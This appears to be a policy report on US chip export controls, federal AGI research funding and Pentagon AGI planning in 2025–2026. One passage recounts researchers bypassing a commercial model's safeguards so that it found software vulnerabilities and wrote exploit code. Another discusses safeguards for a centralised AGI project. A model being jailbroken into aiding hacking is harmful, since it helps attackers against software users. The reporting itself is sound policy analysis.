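The effect on Chinese models is much less obvious. Jin and colleagues note that DeepSeek relied on H800s for both V3 and R1, the models usually cited as evidence that the controls failed. The two models therefore show what a very good team could do with chips that the first rule had mistakenly allowed into China. They are weak evidence about the rules of October 2023 or December 2024, since DeepSeek could keep using the H800s it already had. The Diffusion Rule can't have slowed anyone, because BIS never enforced its main requirements.

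Chinese developers also seem to have adapted. Jin and colleagues counted how often programmers "forked", or made their own copies of, open software projects connected with large language models. Around major US policy events, weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. After the 2022 controls, China's relative research emphasis also moved towards areas such as compressing models and running them efficiently.

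This evidence gives some support to the Brookings argument that scarcity led Chinese engineers to use resources more efficiently, but it shows only an association. ChatGPT and several important open models came out in the same period, and Chinese developers had less access to the leading closed models, so they might have turned to open ones even without chip controls. A rise in forks also doesn't show how much Chinese AI improved, because forking a project takes only a few seconds.

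Critics of the controls can point to the narrowing gap in test scores that Abiri describes. Supporters can answer that the gap might have closed sooner, or that China might have overtaken the United States, if Chinese companies had been able to buy H100s. They can also cite DeepSeek's founder, who complained about the chip ban even though he had commercial reasons to play it down.

Neither side can show what would have happened without the controls, and nobody has produced a convincing estimate of the delay in months. Amodei estimated a seven-to-ten-month gap between the United States and China in January 2025, but that figure doesn't show how much of the gap the controls had caused. The controls made chips scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers and may have delayed their best models by some months, but they did not keep those models far behind. Someone who expected AGI in 2027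 might consider even a few months' delay valuable. The number of chips available to run models may matter more for the military purposes BIS described in 2022, and the controls had a larger effect on that number.

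## Why has Washington both loosened and tightened chip controls since 2025?

Since April 2025, the Trump administration has restricted one Nvidia chip for China, allowed it again, approved a much better one and then restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries. Officials were pursuing conflicting aims: revenue for US chipmakers, Chinese customers who depend on US technology, a trade truce with Beijing and a US lead in AI. David Sacks, then Trump's chief AI adviser, argued that AGI was not close, which weakens the case for strict controls. But officials justified the decisions by citing trade, market share and the leakage of technology to people who aren't allowed to have it.

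| Date | Decision | Direction | Official reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Licence required to sell the H20 to China | Tighter | The chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer |
| May 2025 | Diffusion Rule not enforced | Looser | Burden on companies, offence to friendly countries |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales allowed, with 15% of revenue for the government | Looser | Dependence on US technology, trade bargaining |
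| December 2025 – January 2026 | H200 sales allowed, with a 25% payment | Looser | US jobs, US leadership in AI |
| June 2026 | Licence required for foreigners to use two Anthropic models | Tighter, for 18 days | Diversion to foreign military intelligence |
| November 2026 | Licence required for data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies | Tighter | Circumvention of existing controls |

### The H20 ban and the H20 deal

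Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay just below the 2023 thresholds. On 9 April 2025 the government told the company that it needed a licence to sell the chip in China. According to Nvidia's notice to investors, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed or chip-to-chip communication speed. Officials had targeted the H20's main strength, which the earlier processing score did not measure. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments.

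A month later BIS loosened a different set of controls. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told officials not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, Biden's worldwide licensing system, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS objected that the rule would have burdened companies and insulted dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier, and neither objection depends on how soon AGI arrives.

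At the same time, BIS warned that companies using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked breaking US export law. It also said that anyone supplying chips to a data centre that trained models for Chinese companies should look out for weapons or military-intelligence work. But BIS did not add a clear licence requirement for renting out chips, which became important later.

In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had promised to license sales of its H20 chip to China after all. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology, and that the sales were part of a bargain in which China would supply rare-earth magnets. On 11 August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its US competitor AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. Critics objected that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and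 that export law forbids fees for licence applications.

The deal led to few sales. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about supposed security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of the chips in the quarter that ended in October.

Sacks made his best-known public argument about AGI on 9 August, almost four weeks after Nvidia's announcement. That makes it hard to treat the argument as the cause of the decision, though he may well have held the same view in July. Lutnick's explanation about magnets fits the timing better.

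### The case for sales

Sacks's August post was mainly about the intelligence explosion. He wrote that people who feared AGI had expected one model to improve itself and pull far ahead, but the leading models were at similar levels. If he was right, a lead of some months would not widen, and denying China chips for a year or two would gain the United States little. He measured success in the AI race largely by market share, so the United States would be winning if most of the world ran its AI on American chips and software rather than Huawei's.

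Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put more weight on developers. Programmers who write AI software for Nvidia's chips use its CUDA tools, and moving that software to another company's chips takes time and money. Chinese engineers who can't buy Nvidia chips have to make that move, and their work improves Chinese chips, which other countries may later buy. In May 2025 Huang called the export controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years.

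Huang's case did not depend on AGI being far off. In March 2024 he had said it might arrive within five years, if it meant passing the tests people take. But dependence on CUDA gives Washington influence only after Chinese companies have kept choosing Nvidia for years, so anyone who expects AGI in 2028 has little reason to sell them chips today to gain that influence. Huang may still be right about software, but Nvidia stood to earn billions of dollars from the sales, which is a reason to look for evidence from people with no financial interest in them.

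In December 2025 Sacks himself said that China was rejecting the chips on offer because it wanted to become independent in semiconductors. If so, sales would create less dependence than he had hoped, but they would also do less harm than his critics feared because China would buy fewer chips.

The other half of Sacks's case looks weaker than it did in 2025. In November 2026, METR found that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic, as one would expect early in the feedback loop that Sacks dismissed. The finding doesn't show that the loop will run away, but it makes "not imminent" a much riskier basis for selling chips.

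### The critics

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, objected to the H20 sales in July 2025. He told Lutnick that the chip was very good at running trained models and much better than anything China could make in large numbers. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the committee's senior Democrat, also opposed the sales. Both could object without relying on an AGI forecast because the Chinese armed forces could use such chips immediately.

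Researchers at the Institute for Progress and the Council on Foreign Relations argued that China couldn't make enough good AI chips for itself and that exports would shrink the US advantage in total computing power. Chris McGuire of the Council, who had worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, thought Huawei was falling further behind Nvidia.

The two sides disagree most about whether an imported chip replaces a Huawei chip or adds to China's supply. Each Nvidia chip adds to the total as long as Chinese manufacturers can sell everything they make, but it takes a sale from Huawei once they can make more than their customers want. SMIC's low output of advanced wafers suggests that Chinese manufacturers could still sell everything they made in 2025. The extra computing power would have arrived immediately, while the damage to Huawei would have come years later, if at all. A short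 AGI timeline makes the case of critics of the exports much stronger, even though most of them cited China's chip shortage and its military rather than AGI.

### H200s for China

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the United States would receive 25%. The deal excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. The H200's processing score is about the same as the H100's and nearly seven times the H20's.

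BIS set out the terms in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. Chips with a score below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes a second moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, if the exporter could certify several things:

- US customers would not have to wait longer for their own orders, and factories would not switch capacity away from them.
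- Shipments of the product to China and Macau would stay at or below half of those to US customers.
- The Chinese buyer would screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.
- An independent US laboratory would test a sample of the chips in the United States before they left.

A hypothetical exporter that had shipped 200,000 H200s to US customers could send up to 100,000 to China. That would be twice the computing power that most friendly countries could each have imported over three years under the Diffusion Rule.

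The testing requirement also helped the government collect the payment. TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, so Nvidia would have to bring them into the United States for testing before sending them to China. On 14 January Trump put a 25% tariff on imports of such chips, exempting those meant for US data centres. A tariff on imports avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports, at least in form.

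BIS described the change as "necessary to ensure the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence", but didn't mention AGI or say how fast it expected AI to improve. It wanted the conditions to ensure only that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States", whereas in 2022 Sullivan had wanted "as large of a lead as possible". A government that expected an intelligence explosion within a few years would be unlikely to settle for staying just ahead, so the wording suggests that BIS was not planning for one. It is also possible that Trump had already decided to allow the sales and BIS had to find a justification for them.

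Because the rule kept some old restrictions, BIS had made it easier to send H200s to China than to Chinese companies elsewhere. A Chinese company could now apply to import the chip into Shanghai, but its subsidiary in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial.

According to the Commerce Department, exports of H200s to China had been minimal by July 2026. The policy had therefore done little by then to increase China's computing power or to keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software.

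### What Congress tried to do

Legislators from both parties proposed to take some of these decisions away from the president. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to US customers before selling them to China. The Senate put it into its version of the 2026 NDAA, but negotiators left it out of the final law in December 2025. BIS's January conditions on US supply share much of the act's purpose but don't give US customers the right to buy first.

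Senators Pete Ricketts and Chris Coons introduced the SAFE Chips Act in the same month. For 30 months, it would have stopped the government from licensing the sale to China of any chips better than those it could already buy. If Congress had passed the bill immediately, the freeze would have lasted until mid-2028. That period covers the years Lifland and Christiano consider most dangerous, but hardly any of the years that matter to someone who expects AGI in 2047.

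The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block chip sales to China, much as it can with arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, so Republicans as well as Democrats opposed the H200 policy. That month the full House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over cloud rental of chips. It had not become law as of 18 November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Any bill that has not passed both houses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses and would have to be reintroduced.

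The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, dated 18 November 2026, gives a chapter to China's "bid to control the AI stack from wafer to weights", meaning everything from raw silicon to trained models. If the commission is right about that ambition, Chinese companies will use US chips only until they can make their own, whereas Sacks and Huang hoped they would keep relying on them. China would also probably keep building its own chip industry whatever Washington sold, which would remove one of the main objections to strict controls, that they push China to build that industry.

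### The order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against AI models made by Anthropic, a US company. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners who defend important software.

Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company now needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

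Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal powers Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. BIS does this through an "is informed" letter, which the Harvard Law Review describes as a confidential notice to one company. The letter takes effect without a published rule.

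Neither power suited the order well. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order covered every foreigner, so Anthropic would have needed a licence even for a Canadian. BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if the software stays where it is. People normally use Anthropic's models this way. An expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the emerging-technology power before, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

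Lutnick's letter cited the risk of military-intelligence use but gave no evidence for it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that a report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it find software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model also wrote code to exploit one. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including some from other companies, and reported that they could do the same things, so it considered the order disproportionate.

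A senior administration official blamed the June order on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the warning (Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Relations were already bad, because Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. No evidence shows that this dispute caused the order, but it is a reason to treat the official account with caution. Anthropic's tests also deserve some caution, because the company wanted to offer its product again.

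The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a letter allowing approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own count, blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but also refused more harmless requests. It also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and work with officials on future releases, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*.

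In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had asked whether he followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before officials identify an emerging technology. They also asked whether other available models had the same abilities. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

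Kessler gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said there had been no interagency review because an "is informed" letter did not need one. He denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said the government had made its own assessment of the model's risks, through CAISI. Asked how the government could make the next company cooperate with a voluntary testing scheme, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

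Officials did not need an AGI forecast to justify restricting Fable 5, because they were worried about the hacking it could already do. In June 2026 a Chinese company could seek case-by-case review of an H200 order, while Anthropic needed a licence to let a Canadian engineer use the model she had helped build. Commerce was treating the most capable finished models as a greater danger than the chips that could train the next ones. That makes sense if the main threat is hacking in 2026, but much less if it is Chinese AGI in 2029.

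The White House also pressured OpenAI, but with a request rather than an order. It asked the company to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small number of approved partners at first, according to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. OpenAI complied but said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

### Rented chips in other countries

Chinese companies that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could rent time on them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose in the ranking of chip importers as new data centres there sold computing power to China. Renting was easier than smuggling and, as far as most lawyers could tell, legal.

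BIS released a rule on 16 November 2026 to limit Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in data centres abroad, to take effect on publication three days later. Exporters now need a licence to send such chips to a data centre if they know that it gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP, the processing score BIS uses for chips. About 760 H100s have that combined score. The limit also applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under US arms embargoes. BIS adds up the chips in linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several buildings.

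The licence requirement still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre in Johor starts selling that much computing power to a Chinese company next year, its owner must get a licence first, even if someone else imported the chips. Operators that already provide such a service have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule also covers remote access used to train models for Chinese companies.

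BIS also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use. US-based companies are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The same rule formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on the weights of powerful closed models, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Washington has given up this general control on model weights five months after it used a private letter to stop foreigners from using two particular models.

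The legal argument resembles the one over Anthropic. BIS had long held that selling computing power is not an export, because the seller ships nothing to the user, and it had backed the Remote Access Security Act, apparently to get authority from Congress to regulate such sales. It now claims that authority under existing law. It says, for example, that a data centre makes a "transfer" when it changes what its chips are used for. BIS also maintains that some of these sales have been illegal since 2023, when it restricted exports "for an entity" based in China, though data-centre owners who took legal advice at the time were probably told otherwise.

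BIS said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (quoted in Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing*, 2026). That is an argument about enforcement, and it doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. METR's report and the shorter forecasts that followed it probably didn't prompt the rule, though they came out in the same month. BIS had warned about rented chips in May 2025, the House had voted on the subject in January 2026, and a 132-page rule usually takes more than two weeks to draft.

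BIS set the threshold low enough to catch quite ordinary AI businesses. Running at full speed for 100 days, 760 H100s would perform about 6.5 × 10^24 operations, around a third of the outside estimates for GPT-4, a model from 2023. Anyone trying to build AGI would need vastly more. BIS did exempt systems that only recommend products or content and don't generate anything new. It evidently cares more about general-purpose AI than about Chinese online retail, but that doesn't show that it expects AGI by a particular year.

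In an unusual arrangement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote BIS's rule and directed the work, according to BIS's announcement. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies were split over whether to issue the rule at all. Such a split would help explain why Washington has both loosened and tightened controls since 2025, because a government whose departments disagree about China can do both in the same year without anyone changing their mind about AGI.

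## Has the prospect of AGI moved federal research money?

The prospect of AGI has attracted a great deal of private money, but public documents show hardly any federal research money committed because of it. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) asked Congress for a programme to build AGI, but Congress has not created one. The Trump administration has since announced more than $5 billion for using AI in science, while asking Congress to cut other research by a larger amount.

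### The call for a new Manhattan Project

The first of the ten key recommendations in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission asked for two specific measures.

One proposal was to let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to provide the money to pay them. Congress normally approves money one year at a time, which is awkward for a company that needs several years to build a data centre. The other was a "DX rating", the higher of two priority levels for defence orders. A supplier that can't deliver everything on time must fill its DX-rated orders first. If the Pentagon gave that rating to an order for 50,000 AI chips, Nvidia might have to deliver them before chips that Microsoft had ordered months earlier. The rating affects only which orders are filled first, so Congress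 would still have to provide the money, although MeriTalk wrote that the rating would give AI projects top funding.

The commission gave no cost for the programme and no date for AGI. Reuters reported at the time that it had offered no specific investment strategy (Tong, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*). Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the commission had left the design to the executive branch. He expected the programme to rely on contracts with AI companies, and pointed out that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also relied on contracts with industry.

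All 12 commissioners, from both parties, approved the report, but they voted on 32 recommendations at once, so the vote doesn't show how strongly each felt about AGI. The wording seems to have been hurried. MeriTalk and the newsletter Hyperdimensional both quoted the commission as writing that AGI would "usurp" the sharpest human minds, but the version now on its website uses "surpass".

### What evidence did the commission have?

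*U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the technology chapter of the USCC's report, found that the United States and its allies led in advanced chips, and that the United States led in total computing power and AI models. It also found that China was advancing quickly and investing heavily, including in military AI. These findings support spending on AI in general, but they don't show that China was trying to build AGI.

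Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, looked for evidence of this in the 793-page report and found AGI mentioned only in the sections recommending that the United States build it. He also found basic errors, such as references to a "ChatGPT-3" that never existed, and compared the claim about China to the missile gap. Lovely argued that anyone with solid evidence would have put it in the report, though he did not claim to know that China wasn't pursuing AGI.

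Kuiken's own argument did not depend on that evidence. He had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover it. The Soviet bomb of 1949 is a good precedent for this advice, and DeepSeek's R1 model caused such a surprise two months after the report came out. But if officials should always assume that China may be further ahead than it looks, no finding that the United States leads could count against the programme. The argument also gives no basis for deciding how much the programme should cost.

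### What Congress did

The large tax and spending law enacted in July 2025 gave the Energy Department $150 million for civilian AI-for-science work and another $115 million for the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons. In December, Congress passed a law directing the Pentagon to set up the committee that is to study AGI. Neither law established a programme to build AGI.

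The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has moved on to other subjects, at least in its publicity. Its list of topics in its 2026 report includes "the AI tech stack" but not AGI.

### What presidents ordered or announced

President Biden signed an order on 14 January 2025 to lease federal land for AI data centres. He told the Pentagon and the Energy Department to find at least three sites each, and aimed to have the data centres running at full capacity by the end of 2027. The companies leasing the land would pay for construction. The order was about "frontier" AI, which it defined by comparison with the best models of the day, and it didn't mention AGI. The 2027 deadline is consistent with expecting AGI around then, as Dario Amodei did, but it is equally consistent with a concern that US companies were short of sites and electricity.

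Trump replaced Biden's order in July 2025 with one meant to speed up permits for data centres. He had already backed Stargate, which OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced at the White House on 21 January. They and their partners intended to invest $500 billion in US data centres over four years. The money was private, although Trump promised to help the companies get the electricity they needed. In its announcement, OpenAI said the partners looked forward to developing AGI "for the benefit of all of humanity".

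The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended investment in AI research, but it could not appropriate money. It also did not take up the commission's proposal. Its drafters knew about the idea, since one of them, Dean Ball, had discussed it in Hyperdimensional, which he writes.

Trump borrowed the commission's comparison in November 2025, when he ordered the Energy Department to start the Genesis Mission, an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". But the mission's purpose is to use AI for science, and the order doesn't mention AGI. The department was to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in a shared platform, and to show within 270 days that the platform could work on at least one scientific problem.

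The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists 18 "challenges" that the programme now covers, with contributions from more than 15 agencies. They range from finding the causes of childhood cancer to designing parts for nuclear weapons, and none is to build a general AI system. The closest is perhaps a plan for self-driving laboratories, which would be very useful to an AGI but are also useful to human scientists. The programme's stated aim is to double the output of American research and development, and the announcement gives no year for AGI.

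The newest official language could mislead someone looking for an AGI programme. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* uses the slogan "America is in a race for *Super Intelligence*" and calls Genesis the country's flagship "SI-for-Science" initiative. Both phrases refer to AI in general, and Genesis had the same purpose before the renaming.

| Decision | Sum | New federal money? | AGI or a date for it? |
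|---|---|---|---|
| USCC proposal (November 2024) | None given | It would have been | AGI, no date |
| Biden's data-centre order (January 2025) | None; companies pay | No | Neither; data centres due by the end of 2027 |
| Stargate (January 2025) | $500 billion over four years | No, private | AGI in OpenAI's announcement, no date |
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | None | No | AGI not named as a goal, no date |
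| Genesis Mission commitments (July 2026) | More than $5 billion | Not stated | Neither |
| AI supercomputers (2027 budget request) | $1.2 billion | No, moved from another law | Neither in the budget line |

### Where the Genesis money comes from

The White House did not disclose how much of the $5 billion was new or how many years it would cover. The Energy Department had earlier awarded $320 million to develop the platform and invited applications for another $294 million. The Institute for Progress (IFP) traced some of this money to the 2025 tax and spending law and most of it to the department's regular budget. The regular budget portion included work that the department's Office of Science was already funding, so officials were partly renaming research they would have paid for anyway.

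Trump's budget request for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, had no separate sum for Genesis, according to IFP. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* calls Genesis a primary focus of the Office of Science, so the programme would get a larger share of that office's budget. But the request for the office is $7.14 billion, which is $1.10 billion (13%) less than Congress provided for 2026.

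The White House also asked to take $1.2 billion from Biden's 2021 infrastructure law to support seven AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories. FedScoop reports that the supercomputers would belong to the department's new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, so the money would not make up for the nearly equal cut at the Office of Science.

The largest cut would be to the National Science Foundation, which has funded AI research for decades. According to Tech Policy Press, Trump asked for $4.0 billion for the foundation, down from about $8.8 billion in 2026. Together, the two cuts come to $5.9 billion a year, more than all the Genesis commitments. Congress may well refuse, as it did when Trump asked for a similar cut to the foundation the year before.

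The White House attributed this budget's savings at the Energy Department to ending green-energy and diversity programmes, not to the prospect of AGI. Someone who expected AGI in 2028 might defend the budget differently, since basic research often takes more than a decade to produce useful results and an AGI could do much of it faster and more cheaply.

### Defence and testing

The Pentagon has come closest to awarding the contracts Kuiken described. In the summer of 2025 it signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. But the agreements paid the companies to adapt their AI for military use, and the combined maximum of $800 million is far too little to fund the development of AGI. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, but about $9.4 billion of that was for aerial drones, which an armed force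 would want whether or not it expected AGI.

For fiscal 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million to set up CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. The Genesis commitments are 500 times as large. Testing is cheap by federal standards, and a government budgeting for AGI within a few years would have an obvious reason to spend more on it.

### How the sums compare

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion from 1942 to 1945. US national output over those four years was about $820 billion, so the project's share was

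2 ÷ 820 = 0.24%.

US output in 2026 is roughly $32 trillion. The same share today would be about $77 billion a year.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware. Most of this is for data centres and their equipment, but some is for other things, such as Amazon's warehouses, and some is for sites abroad.

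| | Spending per year | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–45 | $0.5 billion (average) | 0.24% |
| Genesis Mission, if the agencies spent the whole $5 billion in 2026 | $5 billion | 0.016% |
| Stargate, if its partners invest everything they announced | $125 billion | 0.39% |
| Four companies' planned investment in 2026 | $725 billion | 2.3% |

Even on the table's generous assumption, Genesis is about one fifteenth the size of the Manhattan Project relative to the economy. The four companies plan to invest the equivalent of Genesis every two and a half days. Relative to the economy, their plans are more than nine times the size of the Manhattan Project.

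These figures weaken the commission's case for public funding. The government had to pay for the atomic bomb because no company would have built one in 1942, but companies are already spending far more on AI than Congress would probably provide. A federal programme could still buy things the market provides too little of, such as protection against foreign spies or research on keeping AI under control. But the commission's two specific requests were for contracts and priority for supplies, which would mainly have helped companies do more of what they were already doing.

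### A single government project

Some researchers have considered the much more drastic step of having the government take over AGI development and run it as one project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines how such a project could avoid disaster, but takes no position on whether it should exist.

The president might be able to start a government AGI project under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies. If the government took most of the advanced chips for its own project, nobody else could train a frontier model, and the government would not have to nationalise any company. Lawyers disagree about whether this would work without the approval of Congress or the courts.

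The argument for centralising is largely about preventing theft. RAND concluded that, without state help, companies may be unable to stop determined foreign governments from stealing model weights. One guarded site would be easier to protect than half a dozen companies with thousands of employees.

The project would also be a more valuable target. Despite the Manhattan Project's strict secrecy under the Army, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the plutonium bomb from inside it. Soviet engineers still had to spend years producing plutonium, whereas a government that stole an AGI's weights would need only enough chips to run them. Hastings-Woodhouse also expects the project's leaders to face possible sabotage or military threats from hostile states as it nears completion, whether or not it spurs China to start its own.

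Some of the dangers would come from inside the project. Engineers would probably be the first to notice that a model had become dangerous, but their superiors might be under great pressure to keep going. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes that engineers report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever a model shows an ability on a list drawn up in advance, and each time effective compute grows by a set factor. A smaller factor would mean more reports. If effective compute grew tenfold, reporting at every doubling would produce three reports, while reporting at every sixfold increase would produce only one.

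For emergencies, the proposal borrows from CRITIC, a system US intelligence agencies set up in 1959 to get urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a critical report took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The proposal's other safeguards include an internal audit team and a board of technical experts with legal power to stop the training of new models.

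These safeguards would be hard to combine with the programme the USCC wanted, one "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. A board that can halt training is useful only if the government is willing to lose time. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that the leaders should be ready to give up the race if they can't find a safe way to win it, but a president who had taken over an industry to beat China would find that very difficult.

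### Is AGI a sales pitch?

Belsunces Gonçalves argues that talk of AGI is "deep hype", which can survive for many years, whereas ordinary hype collapses when a product disappoints people. It can last this long because it promises to transform civilisation at an undefined future date, while giving investors and governments the impression that they must act now or miss their chance.

The commission's proposal fits this description fairly well. It was urgent, but it had no date and no testable definition of its goal. Helberg was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the armed forces, so he had a professional interest in the subject, though that doesn't make him wrong. Stargate's partners also invoked AGI when they announced their investment.

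The charge is less convincing as an explanation of federal research spending. Congress did not fund the commission's programme, and officials justified spending on Genesis by promising cures and better materials. If AGI's promoters were seeking federal research money, they have had little success so far.

They can also reply that some of their promises are now specific enough to be proved wrong. Amodei named 2026 or 2027, so by 2028 everyone will be able to see whether he was right. METR's finding that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress is evidence from outside investigators, although Anthropic redacted much of it. And many people who expect AGI soon want developers to slow down, which they would be unlikely to want if their aim were to attract investment.

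Another common reply is that investors are mostly risking their own money. This was more convincing under Biden's data-centre order, which required companies to cover their own costs. Trump's July 2025 order replaced it and told the Commerce Department to offer financial support for large data centres, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. If AGI comes late and the data centres lose money, taxpayers could bear part of the loss, even though Congress never voted for an AGI programme.

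## Is the Pentagon planning for AGI?

In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee to plan for AGI, but there is no public sign that the committee has met. Most of the AI work the Pentagon has announced in 2026 is about getting its people to use AI that companies already sell. Some of that work would help if AGI came soon, but it does little to prepare for a rival's sudden breakthrough or an AI that its operators can't stop.

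### How the AGI committee lost its name

In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 NDAA. Many deal with existing AI. Lawfare, a website on national security law, points to Section 1535 as the part of the law that addresses what future AI might do.

Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, proposed the original committee, on AGI alone, in *S. 2604* (2025). The Senate's version of the NDAA included an AGI Steering Committee as Section 1626, according to the law firm Akin's *House/Senate Defense Committees Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bills*. Negotiators merged that section with Section 235 of the House bill to create the AI Futures Steering Committee, according to the advocacy group ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*. The new committee's six duties are broader than those Rounds proposed.

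| Duty in Section 1535 | Closest duty in Rounds's bill |
|---|---|
| Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any existing system, up to and including AGI | None |
| Analyse the "forecasted trajectory" of technologies that could lead to AGI, over several periods | Analyse their "current trajectory" |
| Assess how adversaries may use AI, including "any pursuit" of AGI | Assess adversaries' path "towards the goal" of AGI |
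| Analyse how advanced or general-purpose AI could affect military networks and future commanders | Analyse the military uses and implications of AGI |
| Write a strategy for adopting and overseeing such AI, including ways for people to override it | Write a strategy for adopting AGI, including ways to finance it |
| Analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI, including AGI, and develop defences | The same, for AGI alone |

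The final text calls for a forecast, which Rounds's bill did not. It also drops the bill's assumption that an adversary is trying to build AGI.

The negotiators also removed Rounds's proposal that the committee consider purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees. This would have been a modest step towards the contracts that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed in 2024. The law calls only for an estimate of the funding, staff and infrastructure that the Pentagon would need.

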